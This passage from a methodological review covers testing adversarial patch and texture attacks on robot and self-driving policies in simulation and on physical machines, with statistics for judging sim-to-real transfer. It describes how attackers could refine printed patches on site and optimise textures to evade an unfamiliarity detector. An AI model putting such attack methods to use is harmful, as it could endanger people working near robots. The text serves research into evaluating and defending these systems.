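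The simulated scene usually needs some tuning too. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) adjusted their simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible. Researchers testing an attack should finish this tuning with the unattacked policy before trying the patch. Otherwise they could adjust the simulator until the simulated and physical failure rates agreed.

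Each scene needs to be run with no patch, with a random pattern of the same size in the same place, and with the attack, both in simulation and on the machine. If either control is missing, ordinary failures, or failures caused by the distraction of any unfamiliar object, are attributed to the attack.

The team also has to define failure identically in both settings before the runs begin. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called the run a failure and one a success. Scoring can also differ between simulator and laboratory. Badithela and colleagues scored a grasp that slipped as 0.25 on the real arm, but their simulated scale had no score between 0 for no grasp and 0.5 for a successful one. Their method corrects for such differences on average, but directly comparing the two scores would not.

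Randomising the order of the runs guards against changes in the laboratory. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same starting positions, without any attack. If the team had run its controls before the reorganisation and its attack afterwards, the attack would have appeared to succeed every time. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of training methods for robots, the researchers ran every policy from one starting position in random order before moving on to the next, which spread the effects of wear, changing light and operator fatigue about equally across the policies. The operator also didn't know which policy was running. In an attack test, the operator can't help noticing whether a patch is present, but doesn't need to know whether it is the optimised one or the random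 one.

Finally, the team publishes every run. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark of VLA models on a real arm, provides video, sensor readings and event notes for each one. If a team publishes only percentages, readers can't match physical outcomes to simulated ones, check whether the team left out awkward runs, or judge the uncertainty. Kress-Gazit and colleagues estimate an 11% chance that a policy with 11 successes in 17 runs is better than one with 15 in 18. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the second policy was better.

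### Correcting for runs that fail anyway

In the ROKAE trial by Wang and colleagues, the patch lowered success on the bottle task from 72% to 12%. The raw failure rate under attack is therefore 88%, but the arm failed in 28% of runs without the patch. If s₀ is the success rate without the patch and s₁ the rate with it, the share of successes that the patch removed is

(s₀ − s₁) / s₀ = (72 − 12) / 72 ≈ 83%

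With 50 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for this share is about 64% to 92%. The formula assumes that the patch never turns a failure into a success, which the team could check with matched scenes.

The correction is small here because the attack was strong, but it matters more when the policy is unreliable and the attack is weak. For example, if a policy fails 46% of the time without an attack and 60% with one, its success rate falls from 54% to 40%, so the attack has removed only 26% of the successes.

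s₀ should be the success rate with the random pattern, to isolate the effect of optimisation. Liu and colleagues' simulated results, with 400 runs per policy and condition, show how much the choice of baseline matters. The table uses one of their two optimised patches for all five policies.

| Policy | Success, no patch | Success, random patch | Success, optimised patch | Successes removed, compared with no patch | Successes removed, compared with random patch |
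|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 66% | 48% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 63% | 60% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 61% | 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 48% | 43% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 72% | 66% |

FastWAM looks slightly more vulnerable than LaWAM when the baseline is no patch, but clearly less vulnerable when the baseline is a random patch, because almost any pattern disturbs it. Someone responsible for the robot's safety may care only about the total effect, but that effect doesn't show whether the optimised attack transferred. If printing left the optimised patch no more effective than a random one, and the random pattern had the same effect on a physical robot as in simulation, FastWAM's success rate would still fall from about 96% to 62%, and without a random control this drop would look like partial transfer.

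### How much a few dozen runs can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For failure rates from few runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If p is the observed rate in n independent runs, its 95% limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when every run fails, which wrongly implies that a few runs can prove an attack always works. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists Wilson intervals for the true success rate after ten runs. The interval is 24% to 76% for five successes and 72% to 100% for ten.

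The next table applies the formula to the targeted rates from the Fetch trial by Lee and colleagues.

| Scene and object | Simulated rate | Fetch runs | Fetch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 22 of 30 | 73% | 56–86% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33–67% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 16 of 30 | 53% | 36–70% |

Each simulated rate comes from 500 runs and is uncertain by about 4 points either way. In scene B, both intervals exclude the simulated rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the loss. In scene A, both intervals include it, but the attack may still have lost some effectiveness. The cube's result is compatible with a loss of 29 points as well as a gain of 4. The intervals for the two scenes overlap heavily, so we can't conclude that the attack transferred in scene A but not in scene B. Pooling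 all 120 physical runs gives a rate of 59%, with an interval of 50 to 68%, against a simulated average of 74%. If the runs were independent, the best estimate is an average loss of about 15 points.

Lu and colleagues reported failures in all nine runs, which puts the lower confidence limit on the failure rate at 70%. That result could come from an attack that always works or from one that works seven times in ten.

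Small samples are normal in robotics. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on VLA models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. The ROKAE arm tests used 50 runs per condition, which is more than usual. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty near a 50% success rate at about 30 percentage points either way for 10 runs and 10 points for 100. *Physical AI* calculates that researchers need about 356 independent runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate at the usual 5% significance level.

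Testing both patterns in the same scenes can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that 25% of scenes fail only under the attack, 5% fail only under the random pattern, 25% fail under both and the rest fail under neither. The failure rates are then 50% and 30%. For the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team would need about 93 runs per condition if it used separate scenes, but about 57 if it tested both patterns in every scene. Small differences still take many runs to detect. Arkhangelskiy estimates that a paired comparison of success rates 5 percentage points apart needs 600 to 1,500 pairs for each type of object.

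Checking the results after each run and stopping as soon as they look convincing raises the chance of a false finding, unless the test allows for it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that does, and in some comparisons it needed up to 70% fewer runs than a test with a fixed number of runs. It also needed fewer runs to distinguish policies when it used scores for partial progress instead of just success or failure. For an attack, such a score might measure how far the gripper had moved towards the wrong object.

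### Runs that share a cause

All of these calculations treat the runs as independent, but the runs often aren't. In the Donkey Car study by Stocco and colleagues, the attack was more severe in simulation in 16 of the 36 configurations, equally severe in 20, and more severe on the physical car in none. A sign test ignores the ties and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 0 if each direction were equally likely. That probability is 2 × (1/2)¹⁶, or about 0.00003.

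That figure is valid only if the 16 configurations are independent, but they come from two network designs, eight from each, on one track. If one network happens to resist its pattern unusually well, that affects all 12 of its runs. The third design, DAVE-2, showed no difference in any of its 12 configurations. Treating each design as one observation gives two results in which simulation was worse and one tie, and the sign test then yields a p-value of 0.5. If all three designs had pointed the same way, the p-value would have been 0.25. Getting below 0.05 would take six designs, all in agreement.

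Counting each design only once understates the evidence, because it ignores what the separate configurations add. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two figures, and with three designs we can't say exactly where. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which robots do a series of jobs without a reset, has the same problem because each job depends on the state left by earlier ones. It recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or adjusting for the dependence, and warns that the standard corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs.

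Arkhangelskiy's robot moves several items in each run. To get an interval, Arkhangelskiy repeatedly draws whole runs at random from the data, recalculates the result each time and measures how much it varies. Drawing individual items instead would make the interval too narrow, because items in the same run share lighting and a starting layout. A transfer study would similarly draw whole networks or whole printed patches.

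The artefact is an easily overlooked cause shared by every run that uses it. Thirty runs with one printed cube can estimate that cube's effect fairly well, but they provide little evidence about the next texture from the same optimiser. When Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues displayed five textures on a monitor beside their car, the effect varied widely between textures. If only 60 runs are possible, testing six patches ten times each would usually provide better evidence about a method than testing one patch 60 times.

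### Four outcomes for each pair

The table counts how many matched pairs of Donkey Car tests failed in both settings, only in simulation, only on the physical car, or in neither. It lists adversarial patterns separately from ordinary image damage such as blur. The counts for image damage may be off by a few because the published tables give slightly different numbers of successful simulated laps.

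| Outcome | Adversarial pattern | Ordinary image damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in both | 22 | 181 |
| Fails only in simulation | 10 | 16 |
| Fails only on the car | 0 | 25 |
| Fails in neither | 4 | 63 |
| Total | 36 | 285 |

A single "transfer rate" in a paper is usually the share of simulated failures that also occur on the physical machine. For image damage, this rate is high, at 181 of 197 (92%), but it leaves out the 25 cases in which only the physical car failed. Those cases matter most to anyone who uses simulation to decide whether a machine is safe.

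Comparing overall failure rates hides disagreements between paired simulated and physical tests. The failure rates for image damage were 69% in simulation and 72% on the car, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the two settings disagreed in 41 of the 285 pairs. These disagreements went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall rates.

With the adversarial patterns, 22 of the 32 pairs that failed in simulation also failed on the car, a transfer rate of 69%. None of the four pairs that passed in simulation failed on the car, but with so few pairs, the 95% Wilson interval for that failure rate extends to 49%.

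Most attack studies can't show how often attacks that fail in simulation work physically, because researchers rarely print a patch that did nothing in the simulator. The printing experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that this may miss some working attacks, since some of the patterns they tuned for print worked on paper but not as digital files. To find such cases, a team would have to build a random sample of the attacks that failed in simulation as well as those that succeeded.

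Some of the disagreement between simulated and physical results is noise. Suppose a scene fails half the time in both the simulator and the laboratory. If the outcomes are independent, a quarter of the pairs will fail only in simulation and another quarter only on the machine, even though the failure rates are the same. Running each physical scene twice would show how often the physical result changes between runs, and only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of a sim-to-real gap. For an attack, the team should also limit the table to scenes in which the policy succeeds without a patch in both settings, and make a second table for the random pattern.

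### Using simulation to tighten a physical estimate

Once a team has matched pairs, it can use cheap simulated runs to reduce the uncertainty in the physical failure rate. Badithela and colleagues do this for ordinary policy evaluation. They run n scenes in both settings and N more in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate is

physical rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ f_j + (1/n) · Σ (Y_i − f_i)

where f is a simulated outcome and Y a physical one. The first term is the average over the extra simulated runs. The second, which they call the rectifier, is the average error of the simulator in the matched scenes. Suppose a patch causes failure in 74% of 2,000 extra simulated runs. In 30 matched scenes, it causes failure in 70% of runs in simulation and 50% on the robot. The simulator is 20 points too high in those scenes, so the estimated physical rate is 74 − 20 = 54%. This works only if the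 matched scenes are a random sample of all the scenes of interest.

Even a badly biased simulator can be useful if the difference between physical and simulated scores (Y − f) varies less from scene to scene than the physical score (Y) does. In one experiment, a real arm tried to pick up 60 different objects, and the researchers simulated the same objects and up to 700 others. Simulated and physical scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations narrowed the 90% interval for the physical score from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same precision from physical runs alone would have taken about a third more of them. In another experiment, the correlation was close to zero, and the extra simulation gave no benefit.

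The four counts allow a rough version of the same calculation for the Donkey Car. With image damage, the variance of Y − f is 0.143 and the variance of Y is 0.200, so unlimited extra simulation could replace at most about 29% of the physical laps. With the adversarial patterns, the variances are 0.201 and 0.238, so it could replace at most 16%. These figures assume that the configurations were a random, independent sample. They weren't, so the true percentages could be quite different.

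A simulator that reproduces each scene very closely can reduce the number of real tests much further. *Sim2Val* (2025) used a related method to combine 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions of the same drives. Estimating the average closest distance to another vehicle with the same precision would have taken 807 real drives without the simulations. Badithela and colleagues caution that the intervals from this method can be too narrow when there are few pairs.

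None of the attack studies described so far combines its runs in this way. A team that tries it would have to measure the correlation with the patch in place, because a simulator that reproduces ordinary grasping or driving well can still render a printed texture badly.

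## Judging whether simulation overstates or understates the danger

Simulated and physical failure rates can differ in either direction. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap between the two settings as

G = | J_sim − J_real |

where J is a policy's average score. The absolute value suits engineers who only want the gap to be small, but it discards the sign, which is what tells us whether simulation overstates an attack or understates it.

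Even with the sign restored, the answer can depend on the measure. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* presents a ball with a 3 cm radius, covered in a texture optimised in a simulator. The researchers 3D-printed the ball and put it in front of a physical two-armed Aloha robot. (The earlier figures for different numbers of cameras came from the simulator.) The table averages the five tasks they ran both in simulation and on the physical robot with the VLA model π0. The cluttered simulation adds random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects.

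| | Tidy simulation | Cluttered simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the ball | 75.8% | 36.6% | 60.2% |
| Success with the ball | 37.2% | 2.4% | 28.4% |
| Percentage points lost | 38.6 | 34.2 | 31.8 |
| Share of successes removed | 51% | 93% | 53% |
| Failure rate under attack | 62.8% | 97.6% | 71.6% |

The ball lowered the physical robot's success rate by fewer percentage points than it did in the tidy simulation, so by that measure simulation seems to overstate the attack. But the physical robot also failed more often under attack, so simulation seems to understate it. The share of successes removed was nearly the same in both. The physical attack was weaker on all three measures than the attack in the cluttered simulation. The paper reports only a "transfer rate" of about 82% for π0, which is the points lost on the robot divided by the points lost in the tidy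 simulation.

These physical figures need some caution. The paper doesn't give the number of physical runs or include any with a plain ball. The transfer rates it lists for ten pairings of task and model all lie between 79 and 84%. With 100 runs per condition, chance alone would typically shift each rate by more than 10 points, so such close agreement is surprising.

### Testing the case for overstatement

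The argument that simulation overstates the danger has three premises: a simulator's clean images carry the adversarial pattern to the policy intact, printing, lighting and the camera can only remove some of that pattern, and the physical machine otherwise runs the same policy. If all three hold, the attack must do less harm on the physical machine.

A pattern stays intact when the researcher pastes it onto a clean image, but a game engine may already weaken the pattern, as Unreal's glare did with some of the car textures covered earlier. Clean images also aren't always easier to attack than real camera images. When Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues pasted their textures into a real camera's feed, the car strayed further than it had in the simulated copy of the room.

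An adversarial pattern optimised on digital images is already fitted to those images, so almost any change from printing, lighting or sensing is likely to weaken it. This isn't true of all physical patterns, because Xu and colleagues made some that fooled a classifier more often on paper than as digital files.

The weakest premise is that the policy is otherwise the same. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether their Fetch robot ran the simulated policy's weights. Even with identical weights, a policy can be much more fragile in one setting than in the other. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found this in tests without adversarial attacks, in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*.

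A Donkey Car and its digital twin drove the same obstacle courses with two control systems. One was a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. Some runs used mixed reality, in which the physical car drives through the real room while software adds rendered obstacles to its sensor images. The table gives the number of runs in which the car left the lane or hit an obstacle.

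| Course | Control system | Simulation | Mixed reality | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easier | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Camera network | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera network | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

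On the harder course, the camera network failed every simulated run and no physical one. It had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked quite different, with a structural similarity of 0.21 (1 means identical). Researchers who added an adversarial patch to that simulation without running a control would have blamed the patch for failures that the renderer caused.

In the unfamiliar room, the same network passed every simulated run and failed every physical one. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this happened because the simulator's visuals stayed the same and didn't reflect how different the real room looked. The samples are small, but the results show that using the same weights in both settings doesn't determine which one will be harder for the network.

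A better reason to expect overstatement is that the optimiser searches for high scores in the simulator, and some patterns score well only because of the simulator's errors. Suppose a team makes a large batch of textures whose failure rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, both in simulation and on the robot, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.7. A texture that scores 70% in simulation will then average about 61% on the robot (40 + 0.7 × 30). The simulator overstates the failure rate of the best texture even though it ranks the textures fairly well. A gradient search moves much further from ordinary textures than picking the best of a batch does, so its results may depend even more on the simulator's errors.

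### Testing the case for understatement

Policies running on physical robots often fail without any attack, which leaves them less margin for error. *ExecGap* (2026), which presents a patch attack on VLA models, reports 50 clean and 50 attacked trials for each of three pairings of robot arm and policy.

| Arm and policy | Success, no attack | Success, attack | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
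| Kinova Jaco2, OpenVLA | 64% | 28% | 56% |
| ROKAE xMate, OpenVLA | 74% | 36% | 51% |
| ROKAE xMate, π0 | 86% | 48% | 44% |

The attack reduced the success rate by the largest proportion in the least reliable pairing, as one would expect if policies with little margin for error are easier to disrupt. But each condition had only 50 trials, so the differences between pairings could be due to chance.

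The textured ball provides stronger evidence, although only from simulation. Clutter halved π0's success rate even without the ball. Adding the ball removed 93% of the remaining successes, compared with 51% on a tidy table. Testing an attack on a tidy simulated table could therefore understate its effect in a messy workshop. But the physical robot lost only 53% of its successes, so a cluttered simulation can also overstate the danger in a particular laboratory.

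Simulators also omit conditions that cause failures. Aljalbout and colleagues mention wear, heat and human behaviour, the last of which simulators usually reduce to preset motions and simple reactions. In the depth-sensor tests on the harder course, the planner never failed in simulation but failed in four of eight physical runs. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the obstacles' true positions, it failed in neither setting. The physical failures therefore came from errors in detecting the obstacles, which the simulated sensor had made too easy. Eight runs is a small sample, but the planner also failed in four of eight mixed-reality runs.

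An attacker who searches only in a simulator can't find a weakness that the simulator doesn't contain. Without Li and colleagues' measurements of real gimbals, for example, a drone simulator would have made the drones look immune to sound. Similarly, a real camera may darken the whole picture when a bright patch comes into view, but an attacker can't find that effect in a simulator whose camera has fixed exposure.

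These arguments show that simulation can miss physical weaknesses, but not that it usually does. Some omissions instead make simulation overstate the danger, such as the lack of trackers and independent emergency brakes in many simulated cars.

### An attacker who adjusts on site

Most physical trials test one finished patch or object. An attacker could print several, see what the robot does and change the colours, size or position before trying again. This is the main reason simulation can overstate how well a single patch or object works and still understate the danger.

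Suppose an optimiser produces five textures, each of which makes a robot fail in 60% of simulated runs. On the physical robot, they cause failure in 20, 30, 45, 60 and 75% of runs. A research team that prints one at random will measure 46% on average and conclude that simulation overstates the attack. That is true of a typical texture, but an attacker who has time to test all five and keep the best will achieve 75%, which is more than the 60% seen in simulation.

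Some evidence suggests that adjustments can help a lot. Chahe and colleagues' screen patches and Xu and colleagues' faint printed patterns both improved greatly once the optimisation accounted for real photographs, but neither study measured how often a robot failed its task. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing a fixed patch from a simulator with one refined on the same robot.

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) argues for simulating an intelligent attacker against teams of patrolling robots, because robots are easier to simulate realistically than human guards. Its attackers look for predictable patrols, not better printed patterns, but the same idea could apply to patches. A simulated attacker that can revise its patch after each run would model a determined person better than a fixed patch would.

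An attacker adjusting on site usually sees only what the robot did, not how its policy responded internally. Each attempt also takes time, and somebody may notice a robot that keeps reaching for the wrong object. The danger also depends on the attacker's access. Sign attacks on commercial cars have mostly failed, which is good evidence about attackers who reuse a published sticker but weak evidence about those who can experiment on the same model of car for a month.

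A low success rate can also be dangerous if the attack has many chances to work. If a patch on a warehouse wall makes a robot fail on 5% of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 passes is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A team that ran ten trials would probably see no failures.

### Trials that never reach print

Published results are unlikely to be a fair sample of attempted transfers. A team whose patch works in simulation but not on the robot has a less striking result to publish, or may keep adjusting the patch until it works. Some less striking results have been published, including the commercial sign tests and the weak monitor attack by Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues, but nobody appears to have measured how many failed transfers go unreported.

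Teams also tend to choose their best attack for laboratory tests. Lu and colleagues compared seven kinds of patch in simulation but report testing only their own, the strongest of the seven, on a physical robot. The robot's failure in all nine runs is therefore weak evidence of how often patches of this general type transfer. The textured-ball study used 13 of 50 simulated tasks, chosen partly because the policies did well at them. That is sensible for measuring an attack, since an attack can't do measurable harm to a policy that already fails, but it makes the results less representative.

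If failed transfers go unpublished, simulation overstates the danger of a typical attack by more than published results suggest. Testing only the best version of a patch has the same effect on estimates for typical patches, though it is a reasonable way to study a capable attacker. Patches that failed in simulation aren't tested physically, which creates the opposite bias because the results miss any that would have worked in the real world. We can't tell which bias is larger.

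### Simulation as a screen

Stocco and colleagues concluded that simulated attacks on the Donkey Car overestimate failures, and that simulation alone is enough for testing such attacks. Both conclusions can be true if every attack that defeats the physical car also defeats the simulated one, even though some attacks might defeat only the simulated car. The physical car would then withstand any attack that the simulated car withstood, and physical tests would be worthwhile only for attacks that defeated the simulated car.

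Their results fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it, because the simulated car passed only four attacked runs, and the physical car passed the same four. Calling every attack dangerous without running a simulation would also have caught every physical failure.

If the claim that simulation alone is enough means that simulation never misses a dangerous attack, a single failure that appears only in physical testing would refute it. If the claim is only that misses are rare, one such failure would change the estimated miss rate from none in four to one in five, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4 to 62%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of tests passed in simulation would fail physically, a team would need 59 independent simulated passes with no failures when repeated physically (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

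In the same study, ordinary image damage such as blur did cause failures that occurred only on the physical car. The outcome was more severe on the physical car in 76 configurations and more severe in simulation in 44. The simulator therefore overstated the danger of the adversarial patterns but, on balance, understated that of ordinary image damage. Overstating danger can't be a general property of the simulator.

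Read strictly, the claim also has a condition that the experiment didn't meet. Stocco and colleagues expect results to carry over to a physical car "with the same DNN model" (the same neural network), but their simulated and physical cars shared only the network's design, not its weights. A team that wants to use simulation for screening should check the simulation with the weights that will run on the machine.

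When a team uses simulation to choose which patches to print, a patch that turns out to be harmless wastes only some laboratory time. A wrong result is more serious when the team uses simulation to approve a defence, because it could put a vulnerable robot into service.

### Predicting physical weakness without a patch

Other researchers have tested whether simulators and similar tools can predict how ordinary changes, such as coloured light or an extra object on the table, will affect a physical robot. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, did this for two grasping policies without simulating any movement. Their method, RoboART, starts with photographs from the beginning of normal runs. An image-editing model alters each photograph, for instance by adding a bin or changing the table's colour, and RoboART then measures how unfamiliar the edited image o looks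 to the policy:

s(o) = average of 1 − cos( φ(o), φ(o_i) ) over the k most similar normal images o_i

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images with s(o) > τ

Here φ(o) is the list of numbers that the policy computes from the image. The team sets the threshold τ so that the share of normal images above it roughly matches the policy's normal failure rate of about 35%.

The RoboART study compared its predictions with more than 500 physical trials under 12 changed conditions. Some results were hard to guess. Changing the table's height lowered the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table's height would matter much more.

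*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used Veo 2, a video-generating model that the team fine-tuned on robot recordings, as the simulator. The model generates the images that should follow from the current camera images and the policy's chosen movements. The policy then responds to the generated images, which makes this a closed-loop test. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

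The team measured errors in ranking with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j ( |R_i − R_j| if the predictions put i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 )

where R_i is the real success rate in condition i. A score of 0 means that every pair is in the right order. The next table sets the predictions of both studies against the physical results.

| Study and policy | Conditions | Agreement with physical results | Error in the predicted success rate |
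|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, policy with a motion planner | 12 | Rank correlation 0.8 | 10 points on average |
| Majumdar and colleagues, policy without one | 12 | Rank correlation 0.7 | 19 points on average |
| Gemini Robotics Team, strongest policy | 4 types of change | Correlation 0.86, MMRV 0.06 | Predictions too low |

RoboART's errors are close to the noise in the physical trials, since about 20 runs per condition leave a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. The Gemini result is less certain than its correlation suggests, because if it rests on only four data points, chance would produce a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The video model also predicted lower success rates than the team measured in both ordinary and changed scenes, so it overstated failure even where it ranked conditions well.

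Some dangers found with the video model turned out to be real. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors lying inside. The Gemini Robotics Team recreated both scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour, though the paper gives no counts. The model also makes errors, such as showing an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

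This success may not extend to optimised patterns. An optimiser selects patterns because they exploit the predictor's errors, whereas nobody chose the coloured lights or plush toys for that reason. An optimised pattern's effect also depends on its details, which an image editor or video model may not reproduce. Veo compresses images into a smaller representation before generating new ones, so it could blur or replace the parts of a patch that make the attack work.

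RoboART also measures how unfamiliar an image is but doesn't predict which way the policy will move the robot. It might therefore give the same score to both of Lee and colleagues' textures, the weak one that only made the gripper's actions wrong and the much stronger one that drew the gripper towards the object. RoboART examines only the first image of each run, so it would miss a pattern that takes effect as the gripper approaches. An attacker who knew about the method could also optimise a texture to keep s(o) low.

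Mixed reality looks more promising, because Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same number of failures in mixed reality as on the physical course in all six comparisons. A team could render a patch into a real robot's camera feed and keep the real room, motors and delays. This test would still leave out printing and lighting, and Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues' textures lost most of their effect when they were shown on a monitor instead of being inserted into the camera feed.

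None of these three studies tested an optimised pattern. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Hingun and colleagues' simple digital test of sign patches poorly predicted the results of even a more realistic digital test.
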